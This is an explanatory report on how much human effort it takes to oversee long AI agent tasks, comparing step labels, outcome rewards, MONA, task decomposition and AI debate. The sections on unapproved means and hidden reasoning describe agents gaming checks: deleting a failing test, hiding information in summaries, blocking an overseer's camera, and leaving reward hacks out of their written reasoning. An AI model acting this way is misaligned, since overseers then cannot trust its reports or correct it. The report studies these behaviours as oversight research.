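PRM800K originally contained 1,085,590 labels, but about a quarter were for quality control or belonged to tasks that labellers couldn't complete. Assuming 30 seconds per label, the total is about 9,000 hours, or four and a half years of full-time work for one person. In an early phase, people labelled several alternatives for every step, and Lightman and colleagues noticed that the labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Later, labellers mostly saw solutions that had the wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In tests with the artificial judge, one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as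 about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

Stopping at the first mistake also saved time. If the booking agent gets 99% of its steps right, independently of one another, a reviewer of the 400-step log reaches the first mistake (or the end) after 98 steps on average. Lightman and colleagues point out that a person who judges a whole solution by reading it also has to look for the first mistake, so the two kinds of judgment take similar time. Stopping there works for a proof, because one mistake is enough to reject it. A software agent may notice its mistake at step 98 and fix it at step 120, so its reviewer has to keep reading.

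### Fewer examples, more labels

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, estimates how the advantage of step labels grows with length. The task is to train a verifier, a model that decides whether a chain of $n$ steps reaches the right answer. The learner sees either one label per chain or a label for each step. According to the thesis, the numbers of chains needed for the same accuracy have the ratio

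$$\frac{T_{\text{outcome}}}{T_{\text{process}}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow at the same rate. For 20 steps, $20/\ln 20 \approx 6.7$, so process supervision would need 6.7 times fewer chains. But each of those chains carries 20 labels, so people would provide $20/6.7 \approx 3$ times as many labels in total. In general, the number of chains falls by a factor of $n/\ln n$ and the number of labels rises by a factor of $\ln n$.

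Step labels can still take less time in total if each one is quick. Let $s$ be the time to label a step and $v$ the time to reach a verdict on the whole chain. If we take the hidden constant to be 1, then

$$\frac{\text{human time with step labels}}{\text{human time with verdicts}} = \frac{s \ln n}{v}.$$

With 20 steps, labelling each step is cheaper if a verdict takes more than three times as long as a step label. For the 400-step booking system, the threshold is six times. At 30 seconds per step, that makes three minutes:

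| How the engineer reaches a verdict | Time per verdict | Total time with step labels, relative to verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log | 200 minutes | 0.015 times |
| Tries out the finished system | 30 minutes | 0.1 times |
| Glances at the calendar | 1 minute | 3 times |
| Runs an automatic test | 0 minutes | Verdicts take no human time |

So step labels could save a lot of time on long tasks that are slow to judge, even though more of them are needed. The saving would also grow with length, since $\ln n$ rises only from 3 at 20 steps to 8.3 at 4,000. But if judging a late step means rereading earlier ones, $s$ grows with length too, and part of the saving disappears.

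The formula $n/\ln n$ needs more support. Guo's theorem gives one error bound for each kind of supervision, and both bounds are proportional to $n/T$ up to logarithms, so their ratio is close to 1. The thesis instead gets $n/\ln n$ from an argument about hidden mistakes. In this argument, $n$ models give right answers equally often, but each has one weak step, in a different place. A learner who sees only final results has to search $n$ places for the weak step, while step labels reveal it directly.

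The advantage therefore depends on models being able to reason differently while producing the same distribution of answers, a condition the thesis calls chain non-redundancy. When this condition fails, the two kinds of supervision need the same number of examples, up to a constant factor. The absolute bounds are also too loose to use, because for a model with 8 billion parameters they contain a factor of around a billion. The theorem applies only to training a verifier. For training the agent itself, Jia and colleagues showed that outcome supervision is harder by at most a power of $H$, which allows a gap of this size but doesn't imply one.

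In an experiment on competition problems with an average of 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the labels. Each chain needs an average of 14.3 labels, so judging each step takes about three times as many labels even with 4.8 times fewer chains. The measured ratio supports the predicted size of the effect for short maths solutions. But a single average length can't establish how the ratio grows with the number of steps, and nobody has tested the formula on 400-step agent logs.

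Wrong labels quickly reduce the benefit of judging each step. If people mislabel a fraction $\eta$ of the steps at random, Guo multiplies the ratio by $(1-2\eta)^2$. With 30% of labels wrong, the ratio for 20 steps falls from 6.7 to 1.1, so the learner needs nearly as many chains as it would without step labels, and each chain needs 20 labels. Labelling errors matter more for an agent's log than for a maths solution, because mistakes in the log are harder to locate.

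People can also write out correct steps instead of marking a model's attempts. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyses a model that generates one binary symbol at a time and learns from complete correct sequences. If the set of rules it might have to learn is simple enough (technically, if it has a finite VC dimension), the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the length of the sequences at all. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ takes no more than

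$$\frac{c'}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, where $c'$ depends only on the set of rules. In the cost formula, the exponent $a$ would be 0. But somebody has to produce each example, and for the booking system that means 24 hours of an engineer's work. Unless suitable examples already exist, the total still grows in proportion to task length.

### Labels without people

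Expert labelling is hard to scale, so several projects, including *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), automated it. Math-Shepherd (2024) has a model finish a solution several times from the same step and labels the step by how often the final answer is right. VinePPO (2024) uses such continuations during training to estimate how much each step contributed. *Automated Process Supervision* speeds up the labelling with a binary search for the first mistake, which needs to test only about nine places in a 400-step log.

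As with advantages, this saves human time only if a program can check the results. Otherwise, even with the binary search, an engineer would have to try out 72 booking systems, eight from each of nine places, which would take 36 hours.

The labels also measure something slightly different from correctness. A wrong step can get a good label because the model often recovers from it. A correct step in a hard problem can get a bad label because the model rarely manages to finish. Suppose a label counts a step as good if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. A correct step from which the model succeeds 5% of the time will then get a bad label with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. Long tasks are full of such steps. (The underlying success rates are also $Q$-values, which Jia and colleagues showed can favour a worse plan if training adds them up.)

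*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba, reported that reward models trained on labels from continuations did worse than those trained on labels from people or from a language model that read and judged the steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests by Zheng and colleagues in which existing step-level reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets. Ordinary language models asked to critique each step did better in those tests.

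Another way to do without step labels is to hope that a judge trained on outcomes learns to check steps by itself, as the reward model of Uesato and colleagues did. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a judge that writes down its thoughts $Z$ about a solution $x$ before predicting whether the outcome $D$ is right. If $Y$ stands for the correct step labels, standard information theory gives

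$$I(Z;Y\mid x) \;\ge\; H(D\mid x) - H(D\mid Z,x) - H(D\mid Y,x).$$

The left side is the information the judge's thoughts contain about the steps. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before any checking, which is small if the judge can guess the outcome from superficial features. The second is the uncertainty that remains given the judge's thoughts, which is small if the judge is accurate. The third is large if the steps only loosely determine the outcome.

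In maths, all three terms tend to be favourable. But a pass-or-fail outcome has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the inequality never guarantees more than one bit of information about the steps, whether there are 10 or 400. A judge may well learn more than that, but predicting the outcome well doesn't prove that it has.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn from outcome supervision when a program checks the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes the training of the first version, R1-Zero. The model received a reward for a correct answer, which a program checked by matching it against a known answer or running code, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The training used no human-written reasoning or step labels.

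The finished model, R1, took more human effort. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They also added a reward for using one language consistently, which slightly lowered performance. Later they trained the model on human preferences to make it more helpful and less harmful. On reasoning tasks, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's leading reasoning model of the time.

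DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes why. In general reasoning, the developers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also concluded that a learned step-level reward always leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developers want, and that repeatedly repairing the reward model would complicate training.

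This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because the two groups used reward models differently. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to pick from a fixed set of solutions. DeepSeek trained its model against the reward through many updates, which gives a model far more opportunity to find the reward model's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same danger for step-level reward models in general, since they learn from imperfect labels and have systematic errors that a model in training can exploit.

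R1 is evidence that step labels are unnecessary when the verdicts are automatic and the model succeeds often enough to learn from them. It isn't evidence that people would need less time to judge whole tasks than to judge steps, because people didn't give the verdicts in that part of the training.

### Steps taken by agents

An agent's step can be harder to judge than a line of algebra. If the booking agent installs a calendar library at step 30, the choice isn't right or wrong by itself, and a reviewer may not know whether it was sensible until the agent connects the reminders at step 200. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that reward models for agents therefore have to estimate an action's value from how the task turned out. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model answers questions by searching documents, and a judge checks both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved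 passages support it.

Some step-level judges have nonetheless made agents more successful. In 2025, Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues built Web-Shepherd, a reward model for agents that use websites, from 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions with checklists for each task. On a set of web tasks, a small agent's success rate was 10.9 percentage points higher with Web-Shepherd as the judge than with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, at about a tenth of the cost. The same year, in *When Agents Go Astray*, Shubham Gandhi and colleagues had a language model watch a programming agent and point out common mistakes, such as repeating the same actions. With this feedback, the agent solved 50.6% of a standard set of programming problems, up from 40.0%.

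In both cases, the gain came from correcting or choosing actions while the agent worked. Neither experiment compared the human time that went into the step-level judge with the time needed for the same number of whole-task verdicts, so they don't show which kind of supervision takes less human time for agents. The programming agent's supervisor needed a list of typical mistakes but no labelled steps, which suggests that a capable general model can replace many of the labels that OpenAI bought in 2023.

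A program can judge some steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives every building block of a solution a contract that states what kind of input the block accepts and what kind of output it must return. If the contract for saving an appointment requires a time with a time zone, the check fails as soon as the agent leaves the time zone out at step 61. No person has to label anything, and the agent can't exploit a type check the way it might exploit a reward model. But the contract only constrains the form of the data, so an appointment with a valid time zone can still be on the wrong day.

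### No reward for results reached by unapproved means

Even where step labels cost more, a developer might want them for safety. Suppose the booking agent can't get the test for double bookings to pass, so it deletes it at step 50. At step 400, all remaining tests pass. Training on the outcome rewards every action in the attempt, including the deletion, which makes the agent more likely to delete tests in future.

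Uesato and colleagues argue that judging each action separately removes the incentive for such tampering. If a reviewer scores the deletion itself, the agent gains nothing from the better test results that follow. The reviewer doesn't need to detect the whole scheme. The argument also covers slow effects that are hard to measure, such as an assistant gradually changing what its users want.

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method in *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ to maximize the expected sum of all rewards from then on:

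$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{H} r(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

MONA maximizes only

$$r(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful at the time. The approval term plays a similar role to the advantage $A^\mu$, except that it comes from a person's foresight instead of from the results of many attempts.

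The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, it summarized loan applications and then decided on them, with a reward that favoured certain applicants. With ordinary training, it learned to hide forbidden information in its summaries. In the third, a simulated robot pushed boxes past a camera that was supposed to stop it after the first one. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera's view. Agents trained with MONA didn't learn these strategies.

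Agents trained with MONA scored lower on the reward they could see than agents trained the ordinary way, which also collected the reward for cheating. This loss was harmless in these settings because the extra reward was for something nobody wanted. On real tasks, MONA would also miss good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose the overseer expects a familiar database design to be worth 0.7 and an unusual one 0.6, but the unusual one is actually worth 0.9. Ordinary training can discover this by trying both, but MONA keeps favoring the familiar design and loses 0.2 each time until someone corrects the overseer's estimate.

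Two- and three-part tasks are also easier to oversee than a 400-step project. An agent can still deceive the overseer within one step, for example by describing the deletion of a test as tidying up. *MONA* presents the method as replacing multi-step reward hacking with single-step reward hacking, which should be easier to notice and fix. The method requires an approval score for every step, so a developer with thousands of attempts will have to train a reward model on a sample of human approvals. That model's errors then become the new weak point.

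### Good steps that judges don't understand

A judge who scores steps has to understand how to do the work. In Uesato and colleagues' example of computer-chip design, anyone can compare two finished layouts by their area and power consumption, but judging the individual design decisions takes detailed expertise. For such work, scoring steps may require a much more expensive judge than scoring the finished result.

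Even a small rate of unjustified rejections adds up over a long task. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Suppose reviewers of the booking system similarly accept an attempt only if they approve every step, and they wrongly reject 2% of good steps. A flawless 400-step attempt would then pass with probability $0.98^{400}$, or about 0.03%. Reviewers could correct for random errors by accepting attempts with a few rejected steps. But they will tend to wrongly reject the same unfamiliar methods each time, and training will remove those methods whether or not they work.

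Judging each step gets harder as models become better than their judges. If a model finds a proof that its judge can't follow, the judge has to approve steps without understanding them or reject steps that may be right. Checking the finished proof by computer avoids both. When no such check exists, it may be easier to judge the work at a few well-chosen checkpoints than at every step, because the judge can see what the steps achieved together.

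### Reasoning that hides what the model does

In maths, people judge the steps of the model's written reasoning. An agent also writes down its reasoning before it acts, and developers read it to check whether the agent is planning to cheat. If training penalizes what the agent writes in its reasoning, the agent may learn to stop mentioning its plans while still carrying them out.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), provides evidence of this. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward depended on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

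If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed about four times as many hacks. In a comparable run where the reward could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

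This was one small run, and its reward wasn't designed as careful process supervision. The result still matters to anyone who wants to copy the method that worked for maths, because scoring an agent's reasoning line by line applies the same kind of pressure. A developer can instead score only the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. MONA's approval scores can work this way.

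Scoring actions takes longer, however, if reviewers must do it without the agent's explanations. A reviewer who reads "deleting this test because I can't make it pass" can reject the action in a few seconds, but if rejections regularly follow such sentences, the agent learns not to write them. To avoid this, the reviewer must judge from the files alone whether deleting the test was justified. If this doubles the time per step from 30 seconds to a minute, judging all 400 steps of the log takes six hours and 40 minutes.

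## Does splitting a long task into parts keep human judgments small?

Judging the booking system's log takes hours because one person has to read all 400 steps. *Decomposition* divides a task into parts small enough to judge and then combines the results. An engineer might judge the booking form, the calendar and the reminder e-mails separately, and a supervisor could then judge the project from a short report on each. If a part is still too large, the engineer can split it again.

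### Counting the judgments

Suppose a task produces 1,000 pages of work, and one person can reliably judge ten pages at a time. A hundred judgments cover all the pages, and each ends with a one-page summary. Ten more judgments cover the hundred summaries, and one last judgment covers the ten summaries of those. That makes $100 + 10 + 1 = 111$ judgments and 1,110 pages of reading. In general, with $n$ pages and groups of $g$,

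$$\text{judgments} = \frac{n-1}{g-1}, \qquad \text{pages read} = \frac{g(n-1)}{g-1}.$$

For 10,000 pages, the same method takes 1,111 judgments and 11,110 pages of reading. Splitting keeps each judgment at ten pages however long the task gets, but the number of judgments and the total time grow in proportion to the task's length.

The total is slightly higher than for one person reading everything, because the judges read 11% more pages and each has to get oriented. If that takes five minutes, orientation for 111 judgments adds more than nine hours to the reading time.

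Splitting also lets a hundred people work at once and finish in three rounds, and none of them has to understand the whole project. It reduces total judging time if that time grows faster than length. Comparing every page with every other page in a set of 1,000 means checking 499,500 pairs, while 111 groups of ten contain only 4,995. But this saving comes from skipping 99% of the comparisons, so judges will miss a contradiction between two distant pages unless both summaries mention it.

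On other work, people have to judge fewer parts to save time. They can judge a random sample, or train one model to work on every part so that a judgment on one part improves the model's work on all the others.

### Summarizing whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried the second approach at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3, which could process only about 1,500 words at once, to summarize novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary was left. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave a rough account of the story so far.

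Labellers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better of two summaries by the model, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. At the higher levels, the labellers compared the model's output only with the summaries it was based on, so they did not have to read the book.

Reading a passage took a labeller about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries took another 1.5 minutes. Labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours, and writing a summary of it took more than one hour. This is over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

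The factor of 50 compares a whole book with a single part. Comparing two summaries of each of the 200 passages, at four minutes per comparison, would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book. The researchers saved time by not labeling every part. All the tasks in the tree are alike, and a model trained only on the opening passages and their combined summary, about 6% of the tasks in a book, did about as well on whole books as one trained on tasks from the entire tree. A longer book therefore requires more runs of the model but not necessarily more labels.

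The best model's summaries were, on average, much worse than summaries by people. Labellers rated summaries of 40 popular books from 2020, which they had read, on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries of individual parts, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next.

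Some mistakes occurred because the model saw each passage without the rest of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller one level up sees only this summary and has no reason to object. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers look things up in the original text, but this would have complicated both the software and the labellers' task. Current models can read a whole novel at once and would probably avoid this mistake, but a person who judges only from summaries still couldn't catch it.

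Looking things up would not always help. If two characters slowly come to resent each other, each sign of it may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the book's main theme is lost at the first level of summaries. Many of the summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he became president.

### Giving each part its own goal

Unlike a novel, which a program can cut up, an agent's work has to be divided into meaningful parts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which an agent delegates parts of its task to sub-agents and rewards them for completing those parts. A person might then only have to reward the top-level agent. The paper also warned that sub-agents might pursue their own rewards at the expense of the overall goal, just as a single agent might.

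Let $H_h$ be the number of parts and $H_l$ the number of steps in each, so that $H = H_hH_l$. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers an expert who teaches an agent by labelling the right choices. If the expert can check a finished part just by looking at its final state, the labelling cost relative to an undivided task is proportional to

$$\frac{H_h + H_l}{H_hH_l}.$$

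With 20 parts of 20 steps, the ratio is $40/400$, or a tenth. If the number of parts equals the number of steps per part, the saving grows as $\sqrt{H}$. The saving depends on being able to tell from a part's final state whether the part is good. A working booking form passes a check of its final state even if it lets anyone read patient records.

Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when people can't judge long work at all. In their setting, feedback is reliable only for sequences of at most $\max(H_h, H_l)$ steps, which is 20 for the booking system. People can therefore judge a plan with 20 goals, or the 20 steps towards one goal, but not all 400 steps together.

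The agent receives a score for each step in a part, plus a bonus if it ends the part in the agreed goal state. The bonus is at least $2H$, twice the maximum total step score for a whole attempt. Without the bonus, the agent might build an impressive booking form that saves appointments in a format the calendar can't read.

If people give numerical scores, judging the parts is enough. Over $K$ attempts, the total loss compared with the best policy for the given goals is at most of order

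$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\text{Reg}_i(n_i) + H\sqrt{n_i}\Big),$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $M$ is the number of different kinds of part, $n_i$ is how often the agent attempts kind $i$, and $\text{Reg}_i$ bounds the loss while it learns that kind. The losses from different parts add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning method, $\text{Reg}_i$ also grows as $\sqrt{n_i}$, and the number of attempts needed for a given average loss is then proportional to $M$. If all 20 parts of a project were of the same kind, the agent would need about a twentieth as many attempts as if they were all different.

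However, a person still scores the steps of all 20 parts in each attempt, for a total of 400 steps. As with the page count, splitting the task makes it possible for people to judge long work, but doesn't reduce how much they have to read per attempt.

Comparisons can require judgments of the plan too. An engineer who compares two calendars, and then two sets of reminder e-mails, never reveals whether the clinic would gain more from a better calendar or from better reminders. Yan and Lipton prove that on some tasks, no number of comparisons within parts can make up for this. The engineer also has to compare plans, and can do so in two ways:

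| When comparing plans, the engineer assumes | Error after $N_l$ comparisons of parts and $N_h$ of plans |
|---|---|
| The agent's current skill at each part | of order $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ |
| Perfect execution of each part | of order $N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$ |

It is easier to assume perfect execution, because the engineer doesn't have to track what the agent can currently do. But under that assumption, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 10,000 comparisons of parts instead of 100, ignoring constants.

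These results assume that someone has already supplied good goals and that the agent can reach each one with certainty. If the engineer's plan has no part for cancelling appointments, the theorem still guarantees a well-built system, but patients won't be able to cancel. Yan and Lipton show that a learner can choose among several proposed sets of goals, but they leave finding good goals to future work.

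### Small errors in many parts

If each of the 111 judgments in the page example has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is $0.99^{111} \approx 0.33$. With 1,111 judgments, the probability is about one in 70,000. Getting all 111 right nine times out of ten requires an error rate below 0.1% per judgment, and that limit falls in proportion as the number of judgments grows.

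EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* shows how quickly errors build up in practice. The research group had GPT-3 solve nested arithmetic expressions either directly or one operation at a time. Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell:

| Levels of nesting | One operation at a time | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Low error rates are also hard to confirm by sampling. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.1% of parts are faulty, a reviewer has to check about 3,000 parts and find no faults. If the task has ten times as many parts and all of them have to be right, the tolerable rate falls to 0.01% and the reviewer has to check about 30,000. The required sample grows in proportion to the length of the task. Sampling saves much more work when a few bad parts are acceptable, as with the thousand patient e-mails.

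Repeating the judgments works better. If three people judge each of the 111 parts and the majority decides, the error rate per part falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance that every verdict is right rises from 33% to 97%. Repetition triples the work, and the calculation again assumes that mistakes are independent.

### A million steps without an error

Models can vote as well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Leading models in 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks when they tried to write out the whole solution.

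The researchers gave every move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The copy saw a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and answered with the next move and the resulting position. Further copies answered the same question until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, all $s$ steps are right with probability

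$$\left(1 + \Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing a million steps without an error. A lead of two gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

The required lead $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows as $s \ln s$. At $p = 0.999$, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead of one more vote. Larger parts need more computation because all $m$ steps in a part have to be right in the same answer, and the total then grows as $p^{-m} s \ln s$. At $p = 0.999$, parts of 1,000 steps increase the computation by a factor of about 3 and parts of 10,000 steps by a factor of about 20,000, apart from small changes in $k$.

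Nobody had to judge the moves, which would have taken a person about 1,450 hours at five seconds each. But people had already supplied the strategy and decided what counts as a step. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having insights from executing a plan, and the million-step run tested only execution. In preliminary experiments, they also had models work out for themselves how to split multiplications of large numbers, and the results were promising.

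The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The position of the disks and the previous move are all a copy needs to apply the strategy. Each step has one right answer, so a program can count votes by exact match. The researchers also already knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps before paying for the full run. The errors were nearly independent. In two runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times.

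Even here, one step took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Long or badly formatted answers were wrong more often and tended to fail on the same steps, so the system discarded them. If a wrong answer were more common than the right one at even a single step, the solution would probably fail. *LEAD* (2026) uses isolated steps on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The current position in Checkers Jumping can also be described briefly, so this test doesn't show whether isolated steps work for tasks without such a description.

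Step 200 of the booking project depends on the existing files, what the clinic wants and the reasons for earlier decisions. Two good versions of the reminder code will almost never match exactly, so a person or another model would have to decide whether they are equivalent.

### Can most tasks be split?

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people or models can solve most hard intellectual problems by splitting them into small, self-contained questions. The research organisation Ought tested it in 2018 with a relay, described in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each participant worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

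One participant recalled making good progress when the notes contained a specific request, such as for a fast test for prime numbers. At other times there were ten pages of notes, and reading them took the full ten minutes. One of the organisers thought the result was weak evidence about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could also explain it.

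Ought (2020) later tested whether people can judge an argument in pieces. One expert read a film review, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations against them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. (In debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides, the judge usually sees the whole exchange.) A claim passed only if every step looked sound to its judge.

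| Version | Judgments per claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with quotations | 7 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 32 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the pieces clearly helped. But the second version used more than four times as many judgments, and with so few claims, a difference of four percentage points could be luck. Ought also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other rules gave accuracies as low as 55%. The experiment tested whether splitting works at all, not whether it saves time. The reviews were only about a page long, so anyone could have read a whole review in less time than it takes to make 32 judgments.

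With one set of rules, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, the judges didn't notice that important evidence was missing. Someone who sees only one step can't easily spot missing evidence, and the second expert couldn't quote what wasn't in the review. In another case, the quotations called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", which suggested that they were at school. The review made clear in several places that they were adults, but no short quotation showed this.

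The booking system could have similar faults. Suppose one part writes patients' names into the error log, which helps with debugging, and another sends the error log to an outside support firm, which is common practice. A reviewer of either part might reasonably approve it, but together they leak patient data. Written rules for what each part may pass to the others would prevent this, but only if someone anticipated the problem.

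Parts can also depend on each other in ways that change the plan. The best way to fix a problem with the reminders may be to change how the form stores times. Somebody has to understand both parts to see this, which is why engineers on a team spend so much time explaining their work to one another. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would do much worse than ten people, because most of them would never learn enough about the project. Some expertise is also hard to put into instructions for a judge. An experienced receptionist may see at once that a calendar will confuse patients but be unable to say which rule it breaks.

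Supporters of factored cognition can point out that companies build aircraft and operating systems by dividing the work, even though no employee understands all of it. Copies of one model may also cooperate better than people do, since they don't compete for promotion and developers can reuse a good procedure for every copy. Meyerson and colleagues also argue that an agent that sees only one small step is easier to audit and has fewer opportunities to cause harm. But shared goals don't guarantee accurate reports, and a persuasive mistake can pass from one summary to the next.

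The experiments show that splitting a task can keep individual judgments short, and that models can reliably carry out a very large number of steps if the steps are well defined and the state is easy to describe. They don't show how much other work meets those conditions. The weak results in the relay and film-review experiments came from people with little time and little practice, so trained models might do better. In the million-step puzzle, the models were given the plan, so their success isn't evidence that models can split an unfamiliar project well.

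A developer can measure the problem for a particular kind of work by taking finished projects that clients rejected and having reviewers judge the parts separately. If the reviewers approve every part of 30 out of 100 rejected booking systems, judging the parts misses about 30% of failures. To catch those, somebody has to try out the complete system, which takes longer as the system grows.

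## Can AI systems that argue against each other reduce what the human must check?

Splitting a task keeps each judgment short, but people still have to judge many parts because nobody knows in advance which one is faulty. In debate, a second AI system searches for the fault instead. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to argue in front of a person, who decides which gave the most true and useful information.

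Suppose one AI, Alice, builds the clinic's booking system and writes out all 400 steps. Another AI, Bob, gets a reward for exposing a mistake and points to step 61, where Alice stored appointment times without a time zone. The engineer reads step 61 and decides whether Bob is right. If Alice had taken 4,000 steps, the engineer would still read only one, so the time per judgment would barely grow with the length of the work.

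Narrowing a dispute down this far may take several rounds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer who claims that a function returns the wrong value. The programmer defends the function by tracing the code. The reviewer then objects to one line, which relies on a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the server runs a different version of the library. A person can settle this by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

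### One gate out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. It describes a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes two bits (zeros or ones) and outputs a single bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The *debate query complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, across the debate and the input, to reach the right answer whenever the honest side argues well.

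For a circuit with $s$ gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate, ending with the answer. Bob either accepts this or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits because it picks out one of $s$ gates. The judge then reads three more bits, namely Alice's values for that gate and for its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together. The total is

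$$\log_2(s) + 3.$$

This works because Alice can't give a false answer without writing a wrong value for at least one gate. Suppose the clinic can book a slot only if the slot is free and either the doctor or a stand-in is at work. The slot is free, but the doctor and the stand-in are both away. If Alice claims that the clinic can book the slot, she must write 1 for the final AND gate. That value is correct only if the OR gate for the two doctors is also 1, but both inputs to the OR gate are 0. Alice therefore has to write a wrong value for one of the two gates, and Bob can point to it. If her answer is right and all her values are correct, Bob has no error to point to.

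For a million gates, $\log_2 s$ is about 20, so the judge inspects 23 bits. For a computation a thousand times longer, with a billion gates, the judge inspects 33 bits, only ten more.

The same method also shortens the judge's work. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of the input size $n$, even if it needs exponential time. Their judge may have to do a long calculation to decide who won. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write out this calculation too, and Bob point to an error in it. If the calculation takes $n^k$ logic gates, the judge inspects only $k\log_2 n + 3$ bits.

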